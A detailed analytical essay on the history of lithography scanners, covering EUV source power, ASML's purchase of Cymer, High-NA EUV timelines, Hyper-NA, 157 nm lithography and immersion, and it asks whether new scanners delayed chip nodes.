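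The table below compares the power of EUV sources with the power that production needed. The 55-watt figure comes from *ASML customers ‘intensify’ EUV development* (2013), and the 600-watt figure comes from *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026). Most of the other figures come from Bakshi, Lammers, Fomenkov and colleagues, and ASML.

| Date | Power | Conditions | Needed for production |
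|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2005 | 3 W (laser), 50 W (discharge) | Suppliers' estimates for prototypes | 115 W |
| 2010 | 1 W | First pre-production scanner | At least 115 W |
| Mid-2012 | 10 W | Customers' sites | 250 W |
| Mid-2013 | 55 W | "Routinely", according to ASML | 250 W |
| Mid-2014 | Just over 40 W | First sources for the NXE:3300 | 250 W |
| Early 2016 | 210 W | One hour, on a development source | 200 W |
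| 2018 | 250 W | Volume production | 250 W |
| 2022 | 500 W | Prototype | Already met |
| April 2025 | 1,000 W | Demonstration | Already met |
| February 2026 | 600 W | Most powerful industrial source | Already met |

The sources for the NXE:3300 later reached 80 watts and then 100. If resists had been as sensitive as people assumed in 2004, the source would have been nearly good enough by about 2015, three years before it was. That part of the delay came mostly from resist chemistry and the randomness of photons rather than the source.

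### What broke the stall

The first sources at customers' sites used a simple laser in which the tin droplet acted as one of the mirrors, so the laser fired when a droplet crossed the beam's path. This timed the pulses precisely, but engineers couldn't control their shape, and only 0.8 percent of the laser energy that hit the tin became useful light.

Cymer switched to a small laser that produces a well-shaped pulse and a chain of amplifiers that strengthen it. This raised the output to 30 watts, but the efficiency was still only about 1 percent. Adding a pre-pulse brought the efficiency to 2.5 percent and the output to 50 watts by 2013. Better target shapes and stronger pulses raised the efficiency above 5 percent by 2015. From the first sources to the 210-watt one, efficiency rose about sixfold and laser power three- or fourfold, so better ways of hitting the tin contributed more to the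 increase in output than more powerful lasers did.

Alex Schafgans, one of the light source's engineers, recalls in *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2021) that the team struggled with the new pre-pulse for almost a month before it got one millijoule of light from a pulse. His supervisor told him they had to reach five. At 50,000 pulses a second, five millijoules per pulse gives 250 watts.

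The team later got stuck at 80 watts and spent about a year working out which parts of the design worked and how to scale them up. One cause was that the plasma fed back into the laser and disturbed it. Using data from a module that isolates the laser from the plasma, the engineers worked out what to change, and just before Christmas the prototype reached 160 watts. An improved arrangement of the pre-pulse and main pulse soon raised the power past 200 watts. The team understood the science by then, but the next six months were the most frustrating because the remaining power had to come from a long series of engineering adjustments.

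Droplet spacing sets another limit, because each explosion pushes on the next droplet and can distort it. Farrar and colleagues found that efficiency held steady up to about 60,000 droplets a second and then fell. Their droplets travelled at 60 metres a second, so at that rate they were a millimetre apart. Doubling the speed doubles the gap, which lets engineers fire the laser more often, but it requires higher gas pressure and a sturdier droplet generator.

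The collector was the hardest part to keep working. In early 2011 its reflectivity dropped by 10 percent after two billion pulses, which is only 11 hours of continuous firing at 50,000 a second. A year later, a mirror with a new protective coating showed no loss after 28 billion pulses. By 2017 some collectors had lasted more than 100 billion. Replacing a collector stopped the whole scanner, and so did replacing the droplet generator, which ran out of tin after about a week. These two jobs caused most of the lost time in 2012, when the sources were available about 70 percent of the time. *Performance and availability of EUV Sources in high volume manufacturing* (Brandt, Graham and Fomenkov, 2021) reports that by 2021 ASML's sources were running at 250 watts with 92 percent availability.

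### Buying Cymer

ASML announced in October 2012 that it would buy Cymer for EUR 1.95 billion, and completed the purchase on 30 May 2013. The price was 61 percent above Cymer's recent average share price. ASML wanted to speed up EUV development by putting the two companies' engineers on one team and simplifying the supply chain.

*ASML customers 'intensify' EUV development* gives "under-investment in EUV" as the background to the deal. After buying Cymer, ASML spent the cash from Cymer's profitable DUV business on EUV sources.

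This supports the view that money had been short, but the purchase didn't produce the main ideas. Cymer had already demonstrated the pre-pulse, and its best source had reached 50 watts before ASML announced the deal, according to *ASML to buy Cymer in €1.95BN deal* (2012). Reaching 210 watts took more than another three years. ASML had promised 105 watts for chip production in 2014, and the first sources of the new type produced just over 40 watts that summer. In July 2013 ASML was still aiming for 125 wafers an hour by 2015, a speed it reached in 2018.

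Progress might have been even slower without ASML's money, since each step was harder than the last. ASML engineers had also been working at Cymer before the deal, so 2013 doesn't cleanly separate the periods with and without ASML's help. But if money had been the main obstacle, ASML should have come closer to its own targets once it was paying for everything.

### How much time could money have saved?

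Physics made the source difficult but not impossible. Bakshi's survey listed an efficiency of 5 percent from solid tin in 2005, ten years before Cymer got the same from droplets, but solid tin threw off too much debris to use in a factory. Nigel Farrar of Cymer told Lammers in 2012, "It is not physics; it is engineering." He had an interest in sounding confident, but he turned out to be right that the source was physically possible.

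Engineers couldn't design the light source from theory alone. Even now, the sheets of tin that the pre-pulse makes often curve the opposite way from what theory predicts, according to *A radiation two-phase flow model for simulating plasma-liquid interactions* (2026). Cymer had to build sources and test them, and some of those tests take a fixed amount of time. The surest way to find out whether a mirror will last a year, for example, is to run it for a year.

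More money buys more light sources to test. As of 2012, Cymer had built ten complete sources and kept four for its own work on power, lifetime and reliability. With twenty sources, it could have tried more ideas at once, but each lifetime test would have taken just as long.

Funding was thinnest in the years before that. The US defence research agency DARPA ended its lithography programme in 2005, after spending about $1 billion over 14 years. VerWey notes that Intel put $20 million into Cymer to keep it operating during the slump of the early 2000s. The new owner of TRW, another American source developer, left the field and gave TRW's EUV patents and know-how to a university. Demand for EUV was also weak because DUV kept improving.

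Lack of money is unlikely to explain delays today, so ASML's latest result is a useful check. Its 1,000-watt source fires at 100,000 droplets a second instead of 60,000 and hits each one three times. The first pulse flattens the droplet, the second thins it out, and the third turns it into plasma. Michael Purvis, who leads the technology, sees a reasonably clear path to 1,500 watts and no fundamental barrier to 2,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*. An ASML spokesperson told van Gerven that no obstacles remain to making an industrial version. Even so, ASML doesn't expect to have it in production until around 2030, five years after the demonstration. Some of that wait may be a choice, since ASML says it will have the source ready when customers need it.

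ASML began developing EUV around 2000, and a 250-watt source arrived in 2018. The first seven years went mostly to finding the right kind of source. By about 2007 the industry had largely settled on using a laser and tin, but for about four years nobody spent on the scale that ASML and its customers did later. The last seven years, from 2011, went to making the source powerful and reliable in use, and the work had plenty of money for most of that time. If ASML and its customers had started spending that much in 2007, and the final stage had still taken seven years, a 250-watt source would have arrived around 2014.

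More money could probably have saved at most about four years at that stage. From 2007 to 2011, Cymer did work, such as building the first complete sources, that would have taken some time on any budget.

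## Whether High-NA EUV came faster than EUV

High-NA EUV is the best test of whether a new kind of scanner has to take decades to develop. It uses the same 13.5 nm light as the first EUV machines and much of the same equipment to produce it, so ASML didn't have to repeat the long search for a light source. If High-NA had still taken as long as EUV, slow development would look like a permanent feature of lithography.

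High-NA EUV took about 13 years to go from the first designs to the first products, compared with 22 for EUV. Nearly all of the time saved came after delivery, because getting from a design to a delivered machine took ten years, about as long as ASML had needed for EUV.

### Why the field is half the size

Raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 is a 67 percent increase, compared with 45 percent for immersion. *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, a June 2023 set of ASML and Zeiss slides by van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, explains why the companies couldn't just scale up the existing optics.

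The trouble starts at the mask, which is a mirror made of many thin double layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each double layer reflects a little light, and the reflections add up only if they are in step. The wavelength that the stack reflects best is roughly

wavelength = 2 × thickness of a double layer × cos(angle)

where an angle of zero means that the light arrives head-on. A stack built for 13.5 nm light arriving head-on works best at about 13.25 nm when the light arrives at 11 degrees, and at about 12.8 nm when it arrives at 18 degrees. The scanner uses only a narrow band around 13.5 nm, so the mask reflects well up to about 11 degrees and poorly at much steeper angles.

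The light also has to reach the mask at a slant, so that it reflects into the projection optics instead of back the way it came. To keep the incoming and reflected cones of light apart, the slant must be at least half the angular width of a cone, so the steepest ray arrives at an angle of at least the full width. The cone is narrower at the mask than at the wafer, by the same factor as the optics shrink the pattern.

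| Design | NA at the mask | Half the cone's width | Steepest ray, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| NA 0.33, fourfold reduction | 0.083 | 4.7° | 9.5° |
| NA 0.55, fourfold reduction | 0.138 | 7.9° | 15.8° |
| NA 0.55, eightfold reduction | 0.069 | 3.9° | 7.9° |

Real designs need some extra room. Van Schoot and colleagues estimate that the steepest ray in a High-NA scanner with fourfold reduction would be at about 18 degrees, which is far too steep.

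Eightfold reduction solves the problem, but the mask then covers less of the wafer. The pattern on a standard mask measures at most 104 by 132 mm, which fourfold reduction shrinks to a field of 26 by 33 mm. Eightfold reduction in both directions would shrink the field to 13 by 16.5 mm, a quarter of the area. In 2013 ASML and Zeiss considered a quarter-field design with an NA of 0.5, but it would have been slow. They had also considered a full-field design with an NA of 0.45, but the gain over 0.33 was too small to be worth the effort.

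By 2014, designers had noticed that the optics need eightfold reduction in only one direction and can keep fourfold reduction in the other. Light strikes the mask at a slant in only the first direction, so the incoming and reflected cones of light can overlap only in that direction. Optics with two different reductions are called anamorphic, like the lenses cinemas use to project widescreen films. The resulting field is 26 by 16.5 mm.

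A wafer needs twice as many half fields as full ones, and the scanner has to speed up, slow down and turn around for each. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* describes faster stages that make up for this. According to the 2023 slides, the wafer stage accelerates about twice as hard as before and the mask stage about four times as hard, because the mask now travels 8 mm instead of 4 mm for every millimetre of wafer.

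### Making the mirrors

Zeiss makes the optics in Oberkochen, southern Germany. A wider cone of light needs larger mirrors and more machinery to hold them still. Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production* reports that the projection optics have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tons. The illumination system, which shapes the light before it reaches the mask, has another 25,000 parts and weighs more than six tons.

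No existing instrument could check the new mirrors precisely enough, so Zeiss and ASML had to build one. It measures each mirror to nanometre precision in a vacuum chamber about five metres across. The instrument weighs 150 tons, about as much as a High-NA scanner. Peter Kürz, who runs Zeiss's High-NA business, called it the most complex machine the company had ever produced.

Mirror making is slow because each step depends on the one before. Technicians polish a mirror, measure it, remove a little material where the surface is too high, and measure it again, repeating this until the shape is right. They need each measurement to plan the next correction. They then add the reflective layers, and assemble and align the whole set. A second production line would let Zeiss make more mirrors a year, but not finish the first one much sooner.

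Zeiss and ASML saved time by developing the measuring machine alongside the optics instead of before them. ASML also put a "forerunner" set of projection optics into its first scanner to test the new mechanics and electronics before the optics for customers were complete.

Zeiss put about ten million working hours into High-NA research and development, equivalent to roughly 600 people working full-time for a decade at 1,700 hours a year. ASML helped to pay for this by agreeing in 2016 to buy 24.9 percent of Zeiss SMT, the division that makes the optics, for EUR 1 billion. High-NA was therefore well funded from about its third year, and a shortage of money is unlikely to explain much of the decade of development.

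Zeiss also limits how many scanners ASML can sell, as ASML acknowledged in its annual report for 2025 (James, 2026, *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*). Zeiss is expanding the Oberkochen site, but the first new building opened only in July 2026, four years after the groundbreaking.

### What ASML reused

According to ASML, High-NA and low-NA scanners share five of their eight main parts, including the light source and the wafer stage. The source sits at a different angle in the High-NA machine but is otherwise the same. By June 2023 ASML had qualified three sources for the first High-NA model, the EXE:5000, and they met their power target before any customer had a High-NA scanner. By contrast, the source in the first pre-production EUV scanner, in 2010, produced one watt.

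"Shared" doesn't always mean that ASML already had the part, since it developed the faster wafer stage for High-NA first.

ASML split the machine into four modules that different sites could build and test separately. The source came from San Diego, the mask module from Wilton, Connecticut, the optics from Oberkochen, and the wafer module from ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven. The design also makes repairs easier, because engineers can swap a single mirror, or take out the mask stage without removing anything else.

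Work on parts of the process other than the scanner could also start early. ASML used a small 0.5-NA exposure tool at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California to choose the first resists, and imec tested stitching on a low-NA scanner.

### From first shipment to laptops

ASML shipped the first EXE:5000, a High-NA scanner, to Intel in December 2023. The later production model arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble, according to Intel figures cited by Tom's Hardware.

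In June 2024 ASML and imec opened a joint laboratory in Veldhoven, where chipmakers and suppliers could use a High-NA scanner while they waited for their own. ASML (2024) reports that preparations for the scanner and its surroundings began in 2018, and that the lab's machine had already printed lines 10 nm wide. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) lists five EXE:5000s as of July 2025, two at Intel and one each at TSMC, Samsung and the lab. ASML had shipped the production model, the EXE:5200B, that April, and Intel accepted it in December.

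The first products, which came in July 2026, are some of Intel's Core Ultra Series 3 laptop processors, code-named Panther Lake and made in Oregon on Intel's 18A node. Intel confirmed to morethanmoore that these are chips for sale, not test chips, but it doesn't seem to plan to label them, so a buyer can't tell whether a High-NA scanner printed part of a laptop's processor. Naga Chandrasekaran, who runs Intel's manufacturing business, said that qualifying the second type of scanner lets Intel's existing machines produce more. ASML didn't say how many chips this involves.

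In February 2026, van Gerven described ASML's three-phase plan for bringing High-NA into use. Chipmakers first do research on the machine, then run one or two layers on it to see whether it is fit for volume manufacturing, and finally design it into their most critical layers. The Panther Lake chips are real products, but they fit the second phase better than the third. ASML's February estimate of two to three more years puts the third phase in 2028 or 2029.

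### Its own missed dates

High-NA has missed some dates, though by much less than EUV did. An ASML roadmap reproduced by SemiWiki scheduled the first machine for the joint lab in 2023, research machines for customers in 2024 and production machines for customers around 2025. Zeiss expected the first series production in 2025. In *High-NA tee-off has been set*, Bits&Chips reported in 2024 that Intel would use High-NA in production before 2027, and inferred that this meant the 14A node in 2026.

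| Forecast | Due | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First machine in the joint lab | 2023 | Complete by June 2023, lab opened June 2024 |
| Research machines at customers | 2024 | First shipped December 2023 |
| Production machines at customers | About 2025 | First shipped April 2025 |
| Series production (Zeiss) | 2025 | July 2026, on a few layers |
| High-volume manufacturing (ASML and imec, 2024) | 2025–2026 | July 2026, on a few layers |
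| Intel's 14A node with High-NA | 2026 | Planned for 2028 |

The High-NA machines arrived more or less on ASML's schedule, and chipmakers' use of them has slipped by only one or two years. The machines still came too late for Intel to design 18A around them.

The comparison is somewhat biased in High-NA's favour, because these forecasts date from the last few years of the programme, when ASML and Zeiss had settled the design, whereas some of EUV's least accurate forecasts were made ten years ahead. A fairer comparison is with the roadmap in *EUVL into production* (Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner, 2009), which dates from about four years before the first EUV production model, the NXE:3300B, shipped. That roadmap gave the machine a speed of 125 wafers an hour. A later ASML roadmap, in *EUV Source for High Volume Manufacturing* (Fomenkov, 2017), lists it at 55.

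In its 2023 slides, ASML promised 220 wafers an hour for the EXE:5200B, which it now rates at 175. This smaller shortfall may arise because ASML now assumes layers that need more light, not because the machine is slower than promised. The current rating is for a dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre. The slides give no dose, but they also list the low-NA NXE:3800E at 220, a speed ASML quotes for 30 millijoules, so the High-NA figure may have assumed the same dose. If the High-NA scanner spends 60 percent of its time exposing wafers, as Cymer's engineers assumed for low-NA scanners in 2017, cutting the dose from 50 to 30 would reduce the time per wafer by 24 percent. That would raise output from 175 wafers an hour to about 230, if the stages could keep up.

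### 175 or 135 wafers an hour?

SemiWiki's *Scaling with Confidence*, a copy of Intel's statement on the acceptance tests, gives the EXE:5200B's output as 175 wafers an hour. IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026), a Chinese report of a September ASML talk, lists 135 wafers an hour as the specification for volume production.

Stitching probably explains the difference. Tom's Hardware lists two speeds for each High-NA model. For the EXE:5200B, they are 175 wafers per hour without stitching and 135 with it. Stitching takes longer because the scanner has to print each layer from two masks instead of one.

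According to IT之家, ASML said that High-NA throughput would rise from 135 wafers per hour to more than 180, but the roadmap in Tom's Hardware doesn't show High-NA reaching 180 with stitching until 2032 or 2033. ASML may have been comparing a stitched figure with an unstitched one, or 135 may be what the machines achieve so far. The difference matters because a chipmaker that plans its factory around 175 wafers per hour and gets 135 needs about 30 percent more scanners.

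### How ready is it?

The other measures of readiness are clearer.

| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure or target |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed | 1.35 million by mid-July 2026 | 500,000 by December 2025 |
| Availability | 84% in July 2026 | About 80% in February 2026; targets of 90% by the end of 2026 and 93% later |
| Machines running | 10, at four customers | Another 3 on their way or being installed |
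| Overlay | 0.7 nm | 1.1 nm specified for the EXE:5000 |

*The Future Of EUV*, Malik's account of ASML's talks at an SPIE conference, gives the date for the first 500,000 wafers. Most of the other figures come from van Gerven, Reuters and the 2023 slides. Overlay and focus on High-NA scanners are now about as good as on low-NA scanners. In September 2026, Intel said in a statement published jointly with ASML that overlay, throughput and availability were all meeting its expectations.

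Experience with high-NA is accumulating much faster than it did with EUV. Fomenkov reports that low-NA scanners had exposed 1.4 million wafers at customers' sites by late 2017, more than four and a half years after the first one shipped. Fewer high-NA scanners exposed nearly as many wafers in about two years and seven months.

The High-NA machines are still far from a production workload. Between December 2025 and mid-July 2026 they exposed about 850,000 wafers, or around 4,000 a day. With ten machines running, each averaged about 400 a day, while an EXE:5200B working non-stop could expose more than 3,000 even with stitching. The availability figures therefore come from machines in fairly light use. Steady production may reveal faults that experiments don't, although it would also give ASML's engineers more data for fixing them.

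### EUV and High-NA, stage by stage

The table starts EUV in 1997, when ASML began its programme and the American consortium formed. High-NA starts with the designs of 2013.

| Stage | EUV | High-NA |
|---|---|---|
| Start to first machine delivered for research | 1997–2006, 9 years | 2013–2023, 10 years |
| First research machine to first production model | 2006–2013, 7 years | 2023–2025, 16 months |
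| First production model to first chips on sale | 2013–2019, 6 years | 2025–2026, 15 months |
| Total | 22 years | 13 years |

The last two stages took 13 years for EUV and less than three for High-NA. Most of the difference comes from the light source, which was far too weak in early EUV machines. High-NA scanners had a strong enough source from the start, and chipmakers already knew how to run an EUV process.

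The endpoints aren't quite equivalent, because Samsung built its 2019 process around EUV, while Intel can make Panther Lake without High-NA. If High-NA's last stage instead ends when 14A goes into volume production, planned for 2028, that stage lasts about three years and the total is about 15 years, still much shorter than EUV's.

High-NA's first stage was no shorter than EUV's, but it produced a much faster machine. The EUV demo tool of 2006 could expose about five wafers an hour, while the High-NA EXE:5000 can expose 110. EUV had no machine of comparable speed until 2017, 20 years after the start, so by this measure High-NA took half as long.

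ASML had little commercial reason to build the EXE:5000 in much less than ten years. No chipmaker sold a chip made with low-NA EUV until 2019, and few would have ordered a high-NA machine before they knew that low-NA worked. Intel placed the first order for an EXE:5200 in 2022. But hundreds of people at Zeiss were busy for the whole decade, and the new optics depended on a measuring machine that nobody had built before. An earlier start would probably have brought the EXE:5000 forward more than a larger team would have.

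High-NA shows only that ASML can bring a larger aperture into production fairly quickly once the light source works. A scanner with a new wavelength would need a new source, mirror coatings and resists, and might well repeat EUV's delays.

### Hyper-NA

The next increase in aperture, which ASML calls Hyper-NA, is to at least 0.75. ASML and Zeiss described the design in a 2026 journal paper. They expect the machine to be ready in about ten years, according to 快科技's *ASML官宣最强光刻机接班人！Hyper NA EUV光刻机蓝图公布* (2026), a Chinese report on the paper. The machine could reuse the existing light source and would be only slightly larger than a High-NA scanner. Zeiss can already make mirrors that are accurate enough. ASML has started development but hasn't committed to selling the machine.

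The paper gives a resolution of 5 nm, down from 8 nm. Increasing the aperture from 0.55 to 0.75 with the same k1 only gives 5.9 nm, so the rest has to come from a lower k1, about 0.28 instead of 0.33, or from an aperture above 0.75. ASML has also looked at 0.85, which would give 5.2 nm.

Light waves vibrate sideways in two possible directions, and at very steep angles the waves vibrating in one of them stop forming a useful image. Kurt Ronse, who leads imec's lithography research, says in SemiWiki's *ASML aims for hyper NA EUV shrinking chip limits* that this polarization effect quickly destroys contrast above an NA of 0.55. A polarizer could remove the unwanted light, but it would also waste power. Depth of focus would fall from about 22 nm to 12 nm, so the resist would have to be even thinner. Electrons that the light knocks loose in the resist also blur the pattern by about 2 nm, which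 better optics can't fix.

The price is another obstacle. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of about $720 million per machine. ASML hopes to limit the extra cost by putting all its EUV scanners on a common base. *The limits of innovation* (van der Ceelen, 2026) reports that ASML brings out a new base every ten to fifteen years and expects the next one in the early 2030s. It will carry low-NA and High-NA optics and could later take Hyper-NA optics, according to SEMI (2025).

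High-NA took ten years to go from a published design to a machine, even though ASML already had the source and Zeiss could already make the mirrors. A decade may therefore be about the minimum for new EUV optics, but ASML also has no reason to finish early. Jos Benschop told the SPIE conference that the industry would probably need the next step in the second half of the 2030s, an estimate based on how fast he expects chip features to shrink, not on how fast ASML could build the scanner.

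## Testing whether nodes waited for scanners

Intel planned to use EUV at 32 nm, but the scanner wasn't ready, and Intel brought the node out in 2009 without it. A scanner can therefore be years late without delaying a node. Testing whether a late scanner did delay a node requires knowing when everything else was ready and whether the chipmaker had another way to print the critical layers.

### When a late scanner delays a node

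If a node can't be made without the new scanner, its date follows from two others:

node date = the later of (scanner ready + integration time) and (everything else ready)

Integration time is the time a chipmaker needs to build a process around the scanner. At Intel it was two to three years. *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003), an article on the trade site optics.org, reports that Intel needed development tools by the end of 2004 for full production in 2007. For EUV at 10 nm, Sivakumar wanted three years.

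If the chipmaker can use the old scanner for the new node instead, the first term drops out. The new node then needs extra process steps, has coarser features, or both, and the work of making the old scanner suffice becomes part of "everything else".

Here is an invented example with an integration time of three years.

| Case | Scanner + 3 years | Everything else ready | Node date | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
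| Scanner is last | January 2033 | January 2032 | January 2033 | 12 months for everything else |
| Transistor is last | January 2033 | January 2034 | January 2034 | 12 months for the scanner |
| Chipmaker stretches the old scanner | – | July 2032 | July 2032 | – |

In the first case, getting the scanner 18 months sooner would bring the node forward by only 12 months, because something else would then hold it up. In the second, getting the scanner sooner would not bring the node forward at all.

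The third case starts from the same position as the first, but the chipmaker spends six months developing multi-patterning and launches in July 2032, half a year sooner than if it had waited for the scanner. If its chips are also 10 percent less dense than planned, a list of launch dates would show the six-month delay but not the lost density.

### Six generations of scanner

The table applies this test to the record since the late 1980s. Most of the early dates come from Adner and Kapoor's *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), and the immersion dates come from ASML and Nikon.

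| Scanner | First tool | First volume use | Gap | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 248 nm | 1988 (first sale) | After 1994, when sales took off | At least 6 years | 365 nm tools with better masks |
| 193 nm dry | 1996 (first sale) | By 2003, at 90 nm | Up to 7 years | 248 nm, stretched to 130 nm |
| 157 nm | Research scanner, 2004 | Never | – | 193 nm |
| 193 nm immersion | 2004 (pre-production), 2006 (production) | 2007 | 3 years, or less than 2 | Dry 193 nm, with some double patterning |
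| Low-NA EUV | 2013 (first production model), 2017 (first fast enough) | 2019 | 6 years, or 2 | Immersion multi-patterning, down to 7 nm |
| High-NA EUV | April 2025 | July 2026, on a few layers | 15 months | Low-NA multi-patterning |

Chipmakers had an alternative every time, so none of these scanners was strictly necessary for the next node. But the alternatives got harder. Doing without a 248 nm tool in the early 1990s took better masks, while doing without EUV at 7 nm took dozens of extra process steps.

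A gap much longer than three years can mean that the scanner was ready before anyone needed it, or that it wasn't really ready. EUV's gap was six years mostly because the scanners weren't really ready. A short gap suggests that chipmakers used the scanner about as soon as they could. Some gaps are shorter than the integration time because chipmakers had practised on an earlier model, as Intel did with High-NA.

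Chipmakers also used to have more than one supplier. AI Futures Project dates ASML's first 248 nm tool to 1991, three years after another company brought the first one to market, so chipmakers didn't have to wait for ASML's.

### 157 nm, the scanner nobody used

After 193 nm light, the industry planned to use 157 nm light from a fluorine laser. According to an early article in Semiconductor Digest, the industry seemed to face a gap at the 100 nm node that 157 nm could fill. A year earlier, almost nobody had considered 157 nm, because the lens material wasn't good enough. By 2003, the target for 157 nm had moved to the 45 nm node, due in 2007.

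Lenses for 157 nm had to be made of calcium fluoride, a crystal that lets such short wavelengths through. Scanners for 193 nm already contained some of it, but *Intrinsic Birefringence in Crystalline Optical Materials*, by Burnett, Levine and Shirley, says a 157 nm lens might have to be made entirely of it. The 157 nm wavelength also required a new mask material and a new pellicle.

The three physicists found that calcium fluoride is birefringent, meaning it bends light by different amounts depending on the direction in which the waves vibrate. A lens made of it therefore produces two slightly different images. Engineers had seen the effect before but blamed stress in the crystal and expected a stress-free crystal to eliminate it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Burnett and colleagues explain that the effect is a property of the crystal itself and warn that it could undermine the move to shorter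 wavelengths.

Lens designers could make the errors largely cancel by combining crystals in two orientations. But growing lens-quality crystal took about three months, and the redesign held up development by 6 to 12 months. If Intel's schedule had no slack, waiting for 157 nm lithography would have delayed its 45 nm node by about as long.

Intel gave up on 157 nm lithography in May 2003. Peter Silverman, who ran its development of lithography equipment, said Intel had wanted to use 157 nm "very badly" but that the scanner, pellicle and masks would all be late. The decision surprised the industry because Intel had been one of the technology's first champions. Berniker (2003), in *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation*, reported that ASML, Nikon and others had invested billions in 157 nm.

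Others disagreed with Intel. The lens maker Schott insisted that it could deliver suitable lenses by 2007, IBM and Texas Instruments still publicly supported 157 nm, and ASML still planned to build the machines. Silverman thought the technology might be ready for 32 nm in 2009, but by then it would serve fewer nodes, making its cost harder to justify.

Nobody found out whether Schott was right. In January 2004, more than 350 people from 120 companies met in Los Angeles to rate the options and picked 193 nm immersion as the most likely technology for both 2007 and 2009. Hogan, in *Forum Suggests Lithography Driven to Drink*, wrote that 157 nm "seems dead", citing doubts about the cost of its lenses. The Japanese research consortium Selete was still installing a 157 nm scanner that August, according to *193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to Pass Industry Scrutiny* (2004).

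Trybula (2005) concluded in *Status of 157-nm optical lithography* that engineers had solved serious problems between 2000 and 2002, but too slowly to stay ahead of immersion. Adner and Kapoor found that research on calcium fluoride for 157 nm also improved the lenses of 193 nm scanners, which helped the older technology prevail over 157 nm.

### Immersion, the quick success

Immersion improves resolution by raising the numerical aperture:

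NA = refractive index × sine of half the cone's angle

The refractive index of air is about 1, so a dry lens can't have an NA above 1, and in practice the limit was about 0.93. Water has an index of about 1.44 at 193 nm. A lens that focuses light through water at the same angles therefore has an NA of about 1.34, close to the 1.35 of today's immersion scanners.

This gave 193 nm light a finer resolution than dry 157 nm light. The table assumes that a 157 nm lens would have had the same NA as the best dry 193 nm lens.

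| Scanner | NA | Half-pitch limit at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 193 nm dry | 0.93 | 51.9 nm |
| 157 nm dry | 0.93 | 42.2 nm |
| 193 nm immersion | 1.35 | 35.7 nm |

Microscope makers had used liquids in this way for centuries, and IBM described the method for lithography in the 1980s. By the late 1990s lithographers had almost forgotten it, according to *Immersion lithography* (2008), because they thought 157 nm, EUV and electron beams were more promising. Interest revived in 2001, when the researchers Switkes and Rothschild proposed immersion as a way to extend 157 nm. A year later they reported on using it at 193 nm with purified water.

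*How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* (Hofman, 2023) gives ASML's account. In December 2001, ASML researcher Jan Mulkens went to a conference on the problems of 157 nm lithography, where people discussed adding water under the lens. He and his colleagues realised that adding water could extend 193 nm lithography instead, and that chipmakers could keep their masks and resists. He started with a small group, and after the first experiments worked, a team of 20 built a full-size prototype.

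ASML had several advantages. Its scanners already had two wafer stages, so it could measure one wafer dry while exposing another under water. Zeiss found that it could adapt an ordinary lens with slight changes. Philips had already developed an immersion lens for writing optical discs, and ASML used Philips's expertise to hold the water in place.

The prototype produced its first convincing images in autumn 2003. In December, ASML (2003) announced a pre-production scanner, the XT:1250i, with first delivery due in the third quarter of 2004. Its NA was only 0.85, so at first the water improved the depth of focus but not the resolution. By the end of 2004, TSMC had announced working 90 nm chips made with ASML's early immersion machines.

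The water caused defects because bubbles under the lens distorted the image and stray droplets reacted with the resist. ASML could have avoided some of these defects by moving the wafer more slowly, but the machine would then have been too expensive to run. Its engineers worked with a fluid-dynamics professor, Detlef Lohse, and developed a ring around the last lens element that keeps the water in place. Over several years, this let them triple the wafer's speed and cut defects by a factor of about ten.

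Production scanners followed in 2006. Nikon shipped its first in January, and ASML's XT:1700i had an NA of 1.2 and exposed 122 wafers an hour. Immersion therefore went from a conference discussion to a production machine in about four years and to chips on sale in six, while High-NA took 13 years.

Immersion lithography could probably have come sooner, since the physics was familiar and the 193 nm laser had been on the market since 1996. For several years, the industry had no reason to try it because it expected 157 nm lithography to work.

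### 45 nm with and without immersion

Chipmakers produced the 45 nm generation both with and without immersion scanners, so it offers a test of how much the new scanners mattered. Panasonic used immersion and Intel did not. *Intel's 45-nm high-k metal-gate process* (2007) reports that Panasonic's chips appeared in Blu-ray players in early November 2007, slightly before Intel's 45 nm processors. The Panasonic chips' wiring had a half-pitch of 67 nm, the finest the article's authors had seen.

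Intel used dry scanners, which it said were cheaper and well suited to manufacturing. It exposed the gate layer twice and, as Semiconductor Digest found, drew nearly all the smallest features in one direction. Intel's wires were coarser than Panasonic's, but its transistors were much more advanced, and the process was about twice as dense as Intel's previous one. The lack of immersion scanners doesn't seem to have delayed Intel or kept it from the usual gain in density.

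Intel also chose early. In August 2003, before ASML's prototype had produced its first convincing images, Silverman was planning to make 45 nm chips with dry lenses of 0.93 NA, though he expected a narrow margin for error. By the arithmetic above, a production scanner that arrived in 2006 would have been ready for an Intel node in 2008 or 2009. Intel did start using immersion in 2009, at 32 nm, for what Natarajan, Armstrong and colleagues (2008) call the critical layers.

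Toshiba is more likely to have had to wait for a scanner. Nikon (2007) announced in October that Toshiba would make 43 nm flash memory with Nikon's NSR-S610C, which had begun shipping that February. Flash makers named their processes after the actual half-pitch, and 43 nm is too small for a single dry exposure. Nikon described the scanner as the first that could print even 45 nm lines with enough margin for volume production. The announcement came only eight months after the first shipments, which leaves little time for the scanner to have been available before Toshiba needed it.

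Even Toshiba might have had an alternative. ASML offered a dry scanner, the XT:1450G, that could print 40 nm lines in two exposures. Levenson, an editor in the trade press, gives its speed as 143 wafers an hour, but each wafer had to go through twice, and the two patterns had to line up to within 4 nm. If each pass counts as one wafer in that figure, the machine finished about 72 wafers an hour, compared with 131 for ASML's best immersion scanner of 2007.

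### Why some transitions took eleven years

Adner and Kapoor studied all ten lithography technologies that went on sale between 1972 and 2009, and measured how long each took to outsell the one that dominated the market before it. They used sales data, the tools' published specifications, and interviews with 32 industry experts.

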